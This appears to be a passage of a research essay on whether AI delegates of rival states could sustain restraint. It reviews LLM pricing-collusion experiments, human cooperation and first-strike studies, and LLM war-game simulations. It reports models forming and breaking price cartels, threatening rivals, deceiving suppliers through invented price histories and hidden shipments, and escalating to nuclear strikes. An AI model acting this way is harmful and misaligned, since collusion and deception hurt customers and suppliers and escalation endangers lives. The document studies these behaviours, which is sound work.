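Rival states would probably not use copies of the same model with the same instructions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether restraint survives when the models differ. Each of the market's four sellers used one of four models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. Lee tested 11 compositions: four in which all the sellers used the same model, six in which they were split evenly between two models, and one in which each seller used a different model. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 periods. The instructions were a shortened form of the profit prompt, and the sellers could not communicate.

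With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. If one seller cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others hold theirs, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08, about what they would earn under full competition. By the standard formula, the threat of permanent competition would deter that cut if the discount factor were at least 0.54. Patient sellers could therefore sustain the monopoly price if they were willing to retaliate.

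| Models in the market | Collusion index, measured by profit | Average price | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
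| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 periods contain a price change.

The figure for GPT is negative because the sellers priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted to around 3, so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Something similar happened in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers stayed at 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. These runs show that restraint can be stable and still leave everyone worse off than open competition would.

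The market in which Gemini and Claude were both sellers is the best evidence so far that restraint can carry over to delegates that have never interacted. Two companies developed the models separately, yet the sellers settled in every run and took 92% of the available gain. Q-learning programs, by contrast, lost most of their collusion when they were paired with new partners.

Retaliation again seems to have played a small part. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. They undercut each other for about 30 periods and then almost stopped changing their prices, so a high starting price led to a high final price. After that, when a rival undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time.

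Lee also counted words in the models' notes. Claude, which had the highest index when it had a market to itself, mentioned price wars in 4% of its entries, while DeepSeek, which charged much less, mentioned them in 53%. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was so often in one. Either way, the concern about price wars that Fish and colleagues found in GPT-4 does not explain the differences between models.

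### Who gains and who unsettles the market

In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That small difference gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 and Gemini 0.59. The gap lasted because the Gemini sellers rarely responded to it. Economists call it price leadership when one firm keeps the price up and the others sell more by charging slightly less.

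Gemini still earned far more than it would have under full competition, so a firm might accept the arrangement. But a state in Gemini's position that worried about relative gains would prefer full competition if it subtracted more than about two thirds of its rival's gain from its own.

Without GPT, markets that mixed models settled about as often as markets with a single model, in 50 of 60 runs compared with 52 of 60. But only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT settled. Markets with two GPT sellers usually failed to settle, whichever model they were paired with. The market with all four models had only one GPT seller, and 15 of its 20 runs never settled. In each period, the GPT sellers moved their prices slightly towards their rivals' prices and the rivals responded, so the adjustments never ended.

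These results come from one prompt and one kind of market, using the cheapest model each company offered at its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5.2, which reasoned at length in a market with two sellers, did not drift above the monopoly price on average, so the instability may be specific to the small GPT model rather than common to OpenAI's models. Some of the averages are also unreliable. The market shared by Gemini and GPT had a profit index of 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the ten runs Lee made the next day. Overall, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The large differences between models are much better established than the effect of any particular mixture.

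### Rules with and without enforcement

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied whether rules could stop language models from colluding. In its market, two firms choose how much to produce of two products, and they collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominates one product. The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three pairs both firms used the same model, and in three they used different models. According to Lee, the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

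The researchers graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market compared with the Nash outcome. They did 90 runs under each set of rules. Without any rules, the average grade was 3.1 and half of the runs reached the severe level. Adding a written ban on collusion and market division to each model's instructions did not reliably reduce collusion. A ban with enforcement reduced the average grade to 1.8 and the share of severe cases to 5.6%. To enforce the ban, software monitored the firms' output and responded to suspicious patterns with warnings, then fines, then suspension, and offered a way back to good standing.

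The reasoning behind the enforced ban resembles the condition for restraint in a repeated game, with a penalty from outside in place of retaliation. A penalty deters collusion if

probability of the penalty × cost of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding

If colluding earns an extra 10 per round and has a 25% chance of being penalized, the penalty must be at least 40 to offset the gain. The enforced version also sent each firm a notice every round about its standing and the possible penalties, so part of the improvement may come from the notices rather than the fines.

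Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted to prevent cooperation, while someone hoping for peace between states would want to protect it, but the failure of the written ban matters in both cases. The models were told to maximize profit and not to collude, and the ban made little difference when breaking it had no consequences. A government that told its delegate to gain an advantage while respecting a limit on arms could see a similar result. No outside authority can reliably fine a great power, so enforcement would depend on retaliation by the rival. Most of the models in Lee's markets seldom retaliated once prices had settled.

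### Agreements made and broken

Real delegates might be able to message each other. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. In the company's competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models operate machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. Collusion reached this way is explicit rather than tacit, but the test shows what capable models do when they can make agreements.

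In the July 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The technology site TechFeed reports that the models were told their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms concealed which ones. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the first price agreement began when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when each bottle cost them $1.50. After the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the cut the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded that its rival be fined or disqualified. The management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on any.

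Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model broke 11 truces in total, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It also offered competitors wholesale discounts if they kept to retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused.

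The number of broken truces does not show which model was least reliable, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers acknowledged that the models had recognized the test as a simulation and that the results were closer to anecdotes than to a firm comparison. But even a few cases show that a capable model can propose an agreement, wait for the others to comply and use their compliance against them.

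In another round, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in fewer price cartels than its predecessors. In a later round, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. By September, none of the three models colluded in the four games reported in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. A rival that had studied Claude Opus 5 in July would have learned little about how its successor would treat an agreement two months later.

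The drinks agreement also shows when messages can be trusted. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, messages can prevent an arms race because most governments would rather hold back if they expect their rival to do the same. In a price agreement, each seller wants the others to keep their prices high whatever it plans to do itself. Honest and dishonest sellers would therefore send the same message, so the others learn nothing from it. If two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, promises between their delegates have the same weakness unless each state can verify what the other does.

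### Delegates that meet for the first time

Lee's experiment suggests that language models can reach restraint after far fewer hostile moves than Q-learning programs. Across all 11 kinds of market, each seller was newly undercut about twice on average in the first 30 periods. If each undercut were an attack with a 10% chance of disabling its victim, the victim would have an 81% chance of being able to respond after two attacks. This is much better than with Q-learning, but a 19% risk of losing the power to retaliate is still far too high for a state.

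The models' generous opening moves may not carry over either. A seller that starts with a very high price loses some sales but can lower its price in the next period, so the models risk little by opening high. A state that trusts an armed rival too much at the start may not be able to correct the mistake. Experiments in simulated conflicts can test whether similar models are equally accommodating when the first move is dangerous.

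Prompt sensitivity adds a difficulty that petrol stations do not face. If a state built its delegate on a commercial model, a rival could buy access to the same model and test it thousands of times, but it would have to guess the delegate's secret instructions. GPT-4 priced very differently under two prompts that set the same goal, so even a good guess about the delegate's goal could lead to a poor prediction of its behaviour. That would make it harder for the rival to trust the delegate, or to plan a deviation around its reactions, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with Q-learning programs.

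Restraint would be most fragile among several powers. In Lee's markets, models that reliably settled on stable prices among themselves usually failed to do so once GPT joined them. GPT was not especially aggressive, and in the later periods it usually just matched undercuts, but its constant small price changes were enough to keep the other sellers changing theirs. A delegate that repeatedly shifted its forces for no strategic reason could unsettle its neighbours in the same way, particularly if they could not tell these shifts from preparations for an attack.

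## Human experiments on reaction speed, noise and first strikes

In experiments with people, researchers can change one condition of a rivalry and hold the others fixed, which they cannot do with markets or history. In most of these experiments, students play a small game for money on computers against someone they never meet.

### Faster responses

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma lasting 60 seconds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 10 points, and cooperating with a defector earned nothing. Defecting against a cooperator earned 14 or 18 points, and mutual defection earned each player 4 or 8. In the continuous version, 38 subjects could switch moves whenever they liked and immediately saw their partner's choice. In a slower version, the minute was divided into eight rounds, and neither player saw the other's choice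 until the round ended. In the slowest version, each player chose only once. Each subject met a new, randomly chosen partner in each of 32 games.

The table gives the median share of time in which both players cooperated, after the first 12 games.

| Points for defecting alone / for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight rounds | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
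| 14 / 8 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All games | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In the continuous games, the median player took 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection, about 1% of the game's length, so defecting rarely gained anyone as much as a cent. Offering to cooperate cost equally little, and 95% of the pairs that did not cooperate at the start later did, typically within three seconds. When a player broke off cooperation before the last ten seconds, the pair eventually resumed it 85% of the time.

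Friedman and Oprea then ran three more sessions in which they varied the number of rounds from 2 to 60, with 18 points for defecting alone and 4 for mutual defection. Cooperation hardly began with two or four rounds and came close to the continuous level with 60. The results followed a formula they had derived for the share of time in mutual cooperation:

share = 1 − √2 × T ÷ (10 − P) × lag

T and P are the payoffs for defecting alone and for mutual defection, and the lag is a fraction of the whole game. With T = 18 and P = 4, the formula predicts 96% cooperation at a lag of 1%, 47% at a lag of 12.5%, and none once the lag reaches about 24%. If the same proportion held for a ten-year rivalry, which is very uncertain, a reaction lag of about 2.4 years would rule out restraint.

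Machine speed would add little in a game like this, because people already react fast enough to get most of the benefit. AI delegates would help more in a rivalry where most of the delay comes from slow decisions rather than slow detection.

### Known and random endings

Everyone in these games knew when the minute would end. By backward induction, both players should have defected from the start, yet in nearly half of the continuous cases the player saw no break in cooperation, and in most of the others the player saw the last break within three seconds of the end. Friedman and Oprea explain this by the small risk of waiting. A player who cooperates until the other defects earns at most (T + P − 10) × lag less than with the best possible timing. With the payoffs above, that is 0.12 points at a lag of 1%, or less than one cent, and 1.5 points with eight rounds. Players who don't mind losing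 a fraction of a cent have no reason to defect early, so cooperation does not unravel. But the loss is this small only because it stops as soon as the victim responds. A victim disabled by a first strike can't respond, so its losses continue.

In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2015), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues compared games that ended at a known time with games that ended at a random time. Their 240 subjects, mostly students in Bologna, each played 23 games against 23 different partners and could switch moves about six times a second. In some sessions, every game lasted a fixed 60 seconds, and in others a fixed 20. In the remaining sessions, the computer decided at random at each tick whether the game would continue, and games lasted 60 or 20 seconds on average.

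In the long games, subjects cooperated 66% of the time with a known ending and 67% with a random one. In the short games, they cooperated 63% of the time with a known ending and only 52% with a random one. Dal Bó found the opposite in 2005 in games played round by round, where a known ending reduced cooperation. With experience, pairs in the 60-second games cooperated for longer, breaking off about 18 seconds before the end in their first six games and 7 seconds before it in their last five. Players of slower games usually learn to defect sooner.

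Bigoni and colleagues attribute the poor result in short random games to slow learning. Between 25% and 41% of subjects, depending on the version, began by defecting all the time. By the last five games that share had fallen to 15% in the short random games and to 7% or less in the other three versions. Some games with a random ending last only a few seconds, and constant defection is profitable in those, so subjects took longer to discover that it usually isn't. Bigoni and colleagues also ran games whose lengths varied but were known to the players in advance, and concluded from the comparison that the unpredictability of the lengths slowed learning more than the variation did.

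A known end therefore seems less dangerous than in theory, provided that each side can respond quickly. The time subjects took to learn to cooperate is more worrying for states. At least a quarter of them had to unlearn constant defection over several games with new partners, and rival governments do not get the 23 fresh starts that these subjects had. Many pairs also still defected in the last seconds. This cost them a few cents, but between states the last move could be the attack that decides the contest.

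### Moves that go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied how 384 subjects at a Harvard laboratory played a repeated game in which a computer reversed each intended move with a fixed probability. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but they could not tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. After each round, a pair had a 7 in 8 chance of playing another, so games averaged about eight rounds.

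Under the most favourable payoffs, each player received 6 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who defected alone received 8 and the exploited player lost 2. With these payoffs, subjects cooperated 78% of the time when no moves went wrong, 82% when one in 16 did and 59% when one in eight did. When one move in eight went wrong and the gains from cooperation were much smaller, constant defection was the only equilibrium, and cooperation fell to 32%.

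Even the lower error rate would have ended cooperation in most games if subjects had followed the grim trigger rule. Two players who always mean to cooperate have a 36% chance of getting through eight rounds without an accidental defection when one move in 16 goes wrong, and a 12% chance when one in eight does. But in the games with an error rate of one in eight where theory allows cooperation, subjects cooperated in 63 to 77% of the rounds just after a partner's first defection, against 13 to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before retaliating, and these lenient strategies were among the most successful.

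Some subjects tried to exploit their partners' leniency. Some told Fudenberg and colleagues that they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping the partner would blame the computer. Others opened by defecting because they expected to get away with it. A substantial number defected throughout, though this paid badly when most partners were willing to cooperate.

The finding has some independent support. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a significant effect in the same direction.

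Players in this game risked little by giving a partner the benefit of the doubt. If the partner defected again, a player who cooperated earned 2 points (about seven cents) less than by defecting. States can be similarly patient about a border incident or an intrusion into a minor computer network. They can be much less patient when the ambiguous event might be the start of an attack on their means of retaliation, even though a mistaken response would then do the most damage.

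### Attacks made out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) devised a game for two players, who each receive 1,500 yen and have up to a minute to press a button. If neither presses it, both keep their money. If one does, that player pays 100 yen, the other loses 1,000 yen, and the other's button is disabled. Nobody can earn money by pressing, so the only material reason to press is to stop the other player from doing so first.

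*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up experiment, reports that almost half of the players in the original attacked. Spite could have been the motive, since the attacker ends up 900 yen ahead of the victim. Simunovic and colleagues tested this with a version in which only one of the two players had a working button, so the other posed no threat. Only one player in 26 pressed the button. The large difference between the versions suggests that fear was the motive.

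The fear was reasonable in the sense that almost half of the players did attack, and a player who had guessed this correctly would have attacked too. If two players who both attack are equally likely to be first, a player who thinks the other will attack with probability p expects to lose 1,000p yen by waiting and 100 + 450p yen by attacking, so attacking is better once p exceeds about 18%. The game is a stag hunt, and the players' suspicions of each other led to the attacks they feared.

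In the follow-up, 176 Japanese students started with 1,000 yen and a victim lost only 500. By the same calculation, the break-even point was 33%, but only 19.3% of the students attacked. The attackers would on average have done better to wait, so here they overestimated the danger. A lower attack rate is to be expected when a strike does less damage, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways.

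The students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as outsiders, but the groups were based only on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Rival states have much stronger reasons to distrust each other. Almost all the attackers in the 2013 experiment pressed the button within the first second. Faster reactions would have changed who was hit, but probably not whether anyone attacked.

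Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player can deactivate the other, who then loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and cannot strike back. Across four versions of the game, they found no pure nastiness among players, but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably. Repetition alone evidently does not remove the fear of a first strike when the victim cannot strike back.

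Neither game lets a disabled player retaliate, so neither directly measures how much a secure means of retaliation would help. The payoffs of the 2013 game allow a rough estimate. Suppose the victim could still make the attacker lose 1,000 yen with probability σ. A player who sees an even chance of being attacked expects to lose 500 yen by waiting. If sure of striking first, the same player expects to lose 100 + 1,000σ yen by attacking, so waiting is better when σ is above 0.4. The threat of retaliation would also restrain the other player, making an attack less likely. But the threat works only if players expect the victim to carry it out, and in a game played once the victim gains no money by retaliating.

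Governments make such decisions in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play the button game against each other. Groups that faced a single person attacked most often, although the researchers had expected the most attacks when the opponent was a group. One explanation they offer is that the groups wrongly believed a lone opponent would be frightened enough to strike. If so, a strong state could attack a weak one because it overestimates how afraid the weak state is.

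Fear of a later attack can lead a state to strike first, just as fear of an immediate one can. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a situation in which a declining power must accept an offer or fight before its rival grows stronger. Subjects fought fewer wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself to later offers. Communication and repeated interaction also reduced the number of wars, but of these two, only repeated interaction is available to rivals who cooperate tacitly.

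### People and pricing algorithms

Werner (2021) and Kasberger and colleagues (2026), whom Lee cites, compared pricing algorithms with human subjects in oligopoly experiments. The comparison has little bearing on first strikes, because a seller that loses one round of price competition can respond in the next.

People seem better than simple learning programs at cooperating with strangers. The subjects in the continuous games met a new partner every minute and usually reached cooperation within seconds, whereas Q-learning programs lost most of their collusion when they met new partners. The comparison is inexact because choosing between two clearly labelled moves is easier than choosing among 15 prices. People, like the programs, find collusion harder to sustain with more firms, which Lee says experiments by Huck and colleagues (2004) confirm.

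### Speed, survival and small stakes

Of the conditions these experiments varied, speed had the largest measured effect on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs, cooperation rose from zero with a single choice to about 90% with continuous play, while making one move in eight go wrong lowered cooperation by roughly 20 percentage points. For security rivalry, though, whether the victim survives an attack probably matters more. Quick responses protected players in the continuous games because an exploited player could always respond. In the button game, the victim could not respond, and many people attacked a stranger for no gain except safety. No experiment here varied speed and survival together, so this ranking is an inference from separate games, one of them played only once.

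The stakes were tiny, with Friedman and Oprea's subjects earning about $17.50 on average and the worst loss in the 2013 button game being 1,000 yen, around $9. Larger stakes would not necessarily change behaviour if every payoff grew in proportion. But if the damage from being hit grew tenfold while the cost of striking first stayed at 100 yen, the break-even suspicion in the button game would fall from 18% to 2%. Real leaders might also become far more cautious when lives are at risk, which experiments with such small stakes cannot test.

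Students are also not representative of the people or systems that would make these decisions. In the follow-up to the button game, 30% of the men and 5% of the women attacked. If attack rates vary this much within one university's student body, they could be very different among generals or AI delegates. An AI delegate doesn't feel fear in any obvious sense, but it would have pressed the button if it had calculated its best move from the attack rates in the 2013 game.

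## Language models in simulated conflicts between states

Language models have often attacked each other in simulated conflicts, sometimes on the first move, although similar models kept prices high in simulated markets. Part of the difference comes from how researchers designed the conflicts. In several, the victim can never retaliate, and in the most elaborate one, the two sides gain nothing if both hold back.

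### A game that ends with the first attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used the simplest design. In each period, copies of the same model chose to attack or do nothing, without seeing each other's choice. The instructions ranked the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma and did not mention states or weapons.

In the basic version, two copies played without messages and without knowing that the game would stop after ten periods. Three other versions each changed one feature: they added a third player, announced that there would be exactly ten periods, or let the players post public messages. Each of four models played every version 20 times, for a total of 320 games. The table shows the share that ended in war, meaning that at least one side attacked.

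| Version | GPT-5 | Gemini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Sonnet | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95% | 90% | 75% | 0% | 65% |
| Third player | 100% | 100% | 95% | 30% | 81.3% |
| Known end | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Messages | 90% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 42.5% |

In the basic version, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either player had seen the other act. About 49% of the players attacked, close to the share of people who pressed the button in the 2013 experiment on first strikes. But those people could gain only safety by doing so, whereas the models' instructions ranked attacking a peaceful rival as the best outcome.

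Any attack ended the game, so the victim could never retaliate in a later period. This rule matters most for the comparison with pricing. An attacker risked only that the other side would attack at the same moment and that both would miss any peaceful periods that might have followed. The equivalent at the petrol stations would be a price cut that closed both for good.

How much the loss of later periods should deter an attack depends on what happens after the game ends, and the instructions did not specify this. If the players get nothing more and the payoffs are the earlier 5, 3, 1 and 0, ten periods of mutual restraint are worth 30 and an attack at most 5. A player who expects peace to last if it survives the first period should then hold back unless it is more than 96% sure that the other will attack in that period. But if an attack settles the contest and the winner keeps what it has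 won, attacking is better whatever the other side does.

Sonnet's written reasoning fits the first reading, since it described an attack as giving up a stream of good outcomes for a single better one. GPT-5 wrote that attacking would guarantee avoiding the worst payoff, which makes sense mainly if only the first period counts. The gap between 0% and 95% may therefore exist partly because the models read an incomplete rule differently. Neither reading involves retaliation, so the experiment can't show whether the threat of it would have restrained GPT-5.

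### A third player, a known end and messages

Adding a third player raised the share of games with a war from 65% to 81.3%. If each model had been as likely to attack with two rivals as with one, the share would have risen only to about 71%, so the models also became more likely to attack. Even Sonnet, which never went to war in two-player games without a known end, fought in 6 of its 20 three-player games.

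When the game had a known length of ten periods, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Many of the models' explanations used the textbook argument, which works backwards from the last period. By contrast, the students in the 60-second games of Bigoni and colleagues cooperated just as much with a known ending as with a random one. Models trained on game theory textbooks may apply the argument more literally than people do. Another possible reason for the difference is that the students could respond to a betrayal almost at once, while the models could not respond at all.

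Letting the models exchange messages reduced the number of wars, but the content of the messages cannot explain most of the reduction. Each message became visible only in the next period, so no model had read one when it made its first move, yet first-period wars fell from 51 to 33. Knowing that they could send messages, or writing one, was apparently enough to change some models' first moves. One GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce any attack one period in advance, but this rule could help only pairs that had already survived the first period.

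### Nuclear crises in which peace pays nothing

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models much more opportunity to respond to each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

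On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intention. They then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and both became visible on the next turn. A game could last up to 40 turns. The players therefore moved repeatedly, could monitor each other well and could react quickly, much like the petrol stations.

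They escalated anyway. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level or went beyond it.

| Model | Tactical nuclear strike | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more drastic one. The simulation showed the rival the action but not that it was accidental.

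Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, including warnings as well as strikes, and the opponent backed down after only 25% of them. When the action was a tactical strike or something more severe, the opponent backed down 18% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

The scoring probably explains much of this. The side that took the more drastic action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and its gain was always the other side's loss. A lead of five points won the game outright. Payne compares the simultaneous moves to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the two sides could not both gain from restraint here, because only the difference between their actions counted. This is the k = 1 case of the earlier formula for relative gains. Two petrol stations that cared only about which sold more fuel would also keep undercutting each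 other.

The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the models were told that their state would lose its allies if it backed down, so it is less surprising that none of them made concessions.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 still showed restraint in one game. They played all 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, although one side was slowly losing ground. Two copies of Claude, in a different scenario, took nuclear action by the fourth turn and finished their game by the seventh. Each pair played only one game, so these results could easily be due to chance, but the GPT-5.2 game shows that a model can hold back even when the scoring gives it no reason to.

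### How rivals exploited restraint

GPT-5.2 played cautiously in games without a deadline. It usually announced moderate actions and then took them, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It lost all four of these games against other models. In its notes, Claude cited GPT-5.2's repeated retreats as evidence of empty threats.

GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of them, Claude led by 3.98 points with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 threatened more than it carried out for 18 turns, and Gemini cited that record when it predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes, which the game's accident rule turned into all-out war.

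Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned to exploit its reputation. Either way, the effect on its opponents was the same, because its early behaviour did not reliably predict what it would do near the end. A seller that misjudges a rival's price can correct the mistake later, but Claude and Gemini misjudged GPT-5.2 and lost the whole contest before they could adjust.

The deadline may not have caused the change by itself. The scenarios with deadlines also had the most frightening stories, in which the side that struck first would probably survive, or in which defeat would destroy the government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

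### Calmer instructions

Much of this research began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In each simulation, a single model ran eight invented nations, which chose from 27 kinds of action on each of 14 simulated days. The five models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are now long out of date. Elbaum and Panter (2025) recount in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five escalated early, even from a neutral starting point, and none de-escalated over the two weeks. Their sudden escalations followed no predictable pattern. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained on human ratings of its answers.

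Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to test whether simple changes could reduce escalation. They scored each action from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change to the set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Write about balancing goals and risks before acting | 4.61 | 28% |
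| Write about ways to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |
| Make the model's output almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |

Instructing the model to consider de-escalation reduced nuclear actions from about six across ten simulations to none. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation was much less effective, reducing the average score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

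The experiment supports a narrower conclusion for rival states, because all eight nations received the calmer instructions together. A government can change only its own delegate's instructions, and its rival cannot easily verify them. The scores also did not measure whether a nation achieved its goals. In Payne's games, a cautious GPT-5.2 lost to less cautious opponents.

### Single decisions

Other researchers have asked models for only one decision per trial, which lets them run many more trials but leaves no later round in which a rival could respond.

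Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were to threaten or use nuclear force, but actual use stayed below 2% for every model. These rates are far lower than in Payne's crises, although GPT-5.2 was in both studies. The benchmark does not score models on territory or present an opponent that has just escalated, which suggests that the rules of Payne's game contributed to the high rates there.

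The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A rival would struggle to learn from such a delegate's behaviour. A delegate with even a 1% chance of using nuclear weapons in each crisis would have a 63% chance of using them at least once in 100 crises. A consistent model is not necessarily restrained, though, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

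The models behaved very differently depending on which country they advised. Averaged over all models, the share of nuclear threats and use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Real differences in nuclear policy may explain some of this gap, since the models sometimes cited these policies, including China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Even so, a rival cannot predict a delegate's behaviour from the model alone.

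A small follow-up test was more encouraging. Jensen and colleagues gave the models a sample of questions about arms control and let them propose an alternative to cooperating or refusing. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing cooperation with conditions. Restraint in repeated games is conditional in the same way, although these proposals would still need negotiation.

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models' choices across types of game in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 one-off dilemmas, including arms races, and asked 15 models to choose an action. The table shows how often a model chose the action that was best for both sides together. In Chicken, mutual conflict is the worst outcome for both sides.

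| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

The averages rise where theory predicts, but the individual models differ. Gemini 3 Flash behaves roughly as theory predicts for a game played once, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in the stag hunt. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 instead cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives a player the better result, than in the stag hunt, where they need only trust the other side to cooperate. The earlier argument that states seeking only safety can restrain each other more easily may therefore not hold for delegates built on these models.

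The differences between models would greatly affect their payoffs if they played each other. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the rates in the table imply that Claude 4.5 Opus would average about 0.1 a game against Grok 4.1 Fast, which would average about 4.9. Claude could respond to Grok's defections in a repeated game, but a one-off game cannot show whether it would.

### A rival that cannot retaliate

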